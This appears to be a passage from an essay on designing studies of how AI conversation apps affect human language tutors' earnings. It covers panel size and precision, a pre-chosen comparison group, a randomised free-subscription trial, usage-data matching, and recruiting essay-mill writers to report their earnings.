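The fixed group of tutors matters most, because it keeps people who quit in the average. The group doesn't have to be enormous. With 1,000 language tutors and 1,000 people in a comparison group, researchers could measure the relative change in average earnings to within about nine percentage points either way. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 28 points, too wide to detect anything but a collapse in earnings. Both figures assume that the standard deviation of tutors' monthly earnings is about equal to the average, and that a tutor's earnings in one year have a correlation of 0.5 with those in the next.

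Researchers would have to choose the comparison group, perhaps music teachers, before they saw the results, and ask its members about AI too. They could also offer a random half of the learners a free subscription to an AI conversation app and compare how many lessons with human teachers each half booked. This would directly measure whether the app replaced lessons or added practice, at least for learners who would not have bought it themselves.

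Some usable data already exists. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents research with Upwork that compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. Researchers could use the same approach to match messages about language practice with lesson bookings, by week and country, without revealing any individual's conversations.

Research on an illegal trade would need a different starting point, because essay mills have little reason to share their records. Researchers would have to recruit writers directly, including those who work through someone else's account, and pay them to keep reporting after the orders stop.
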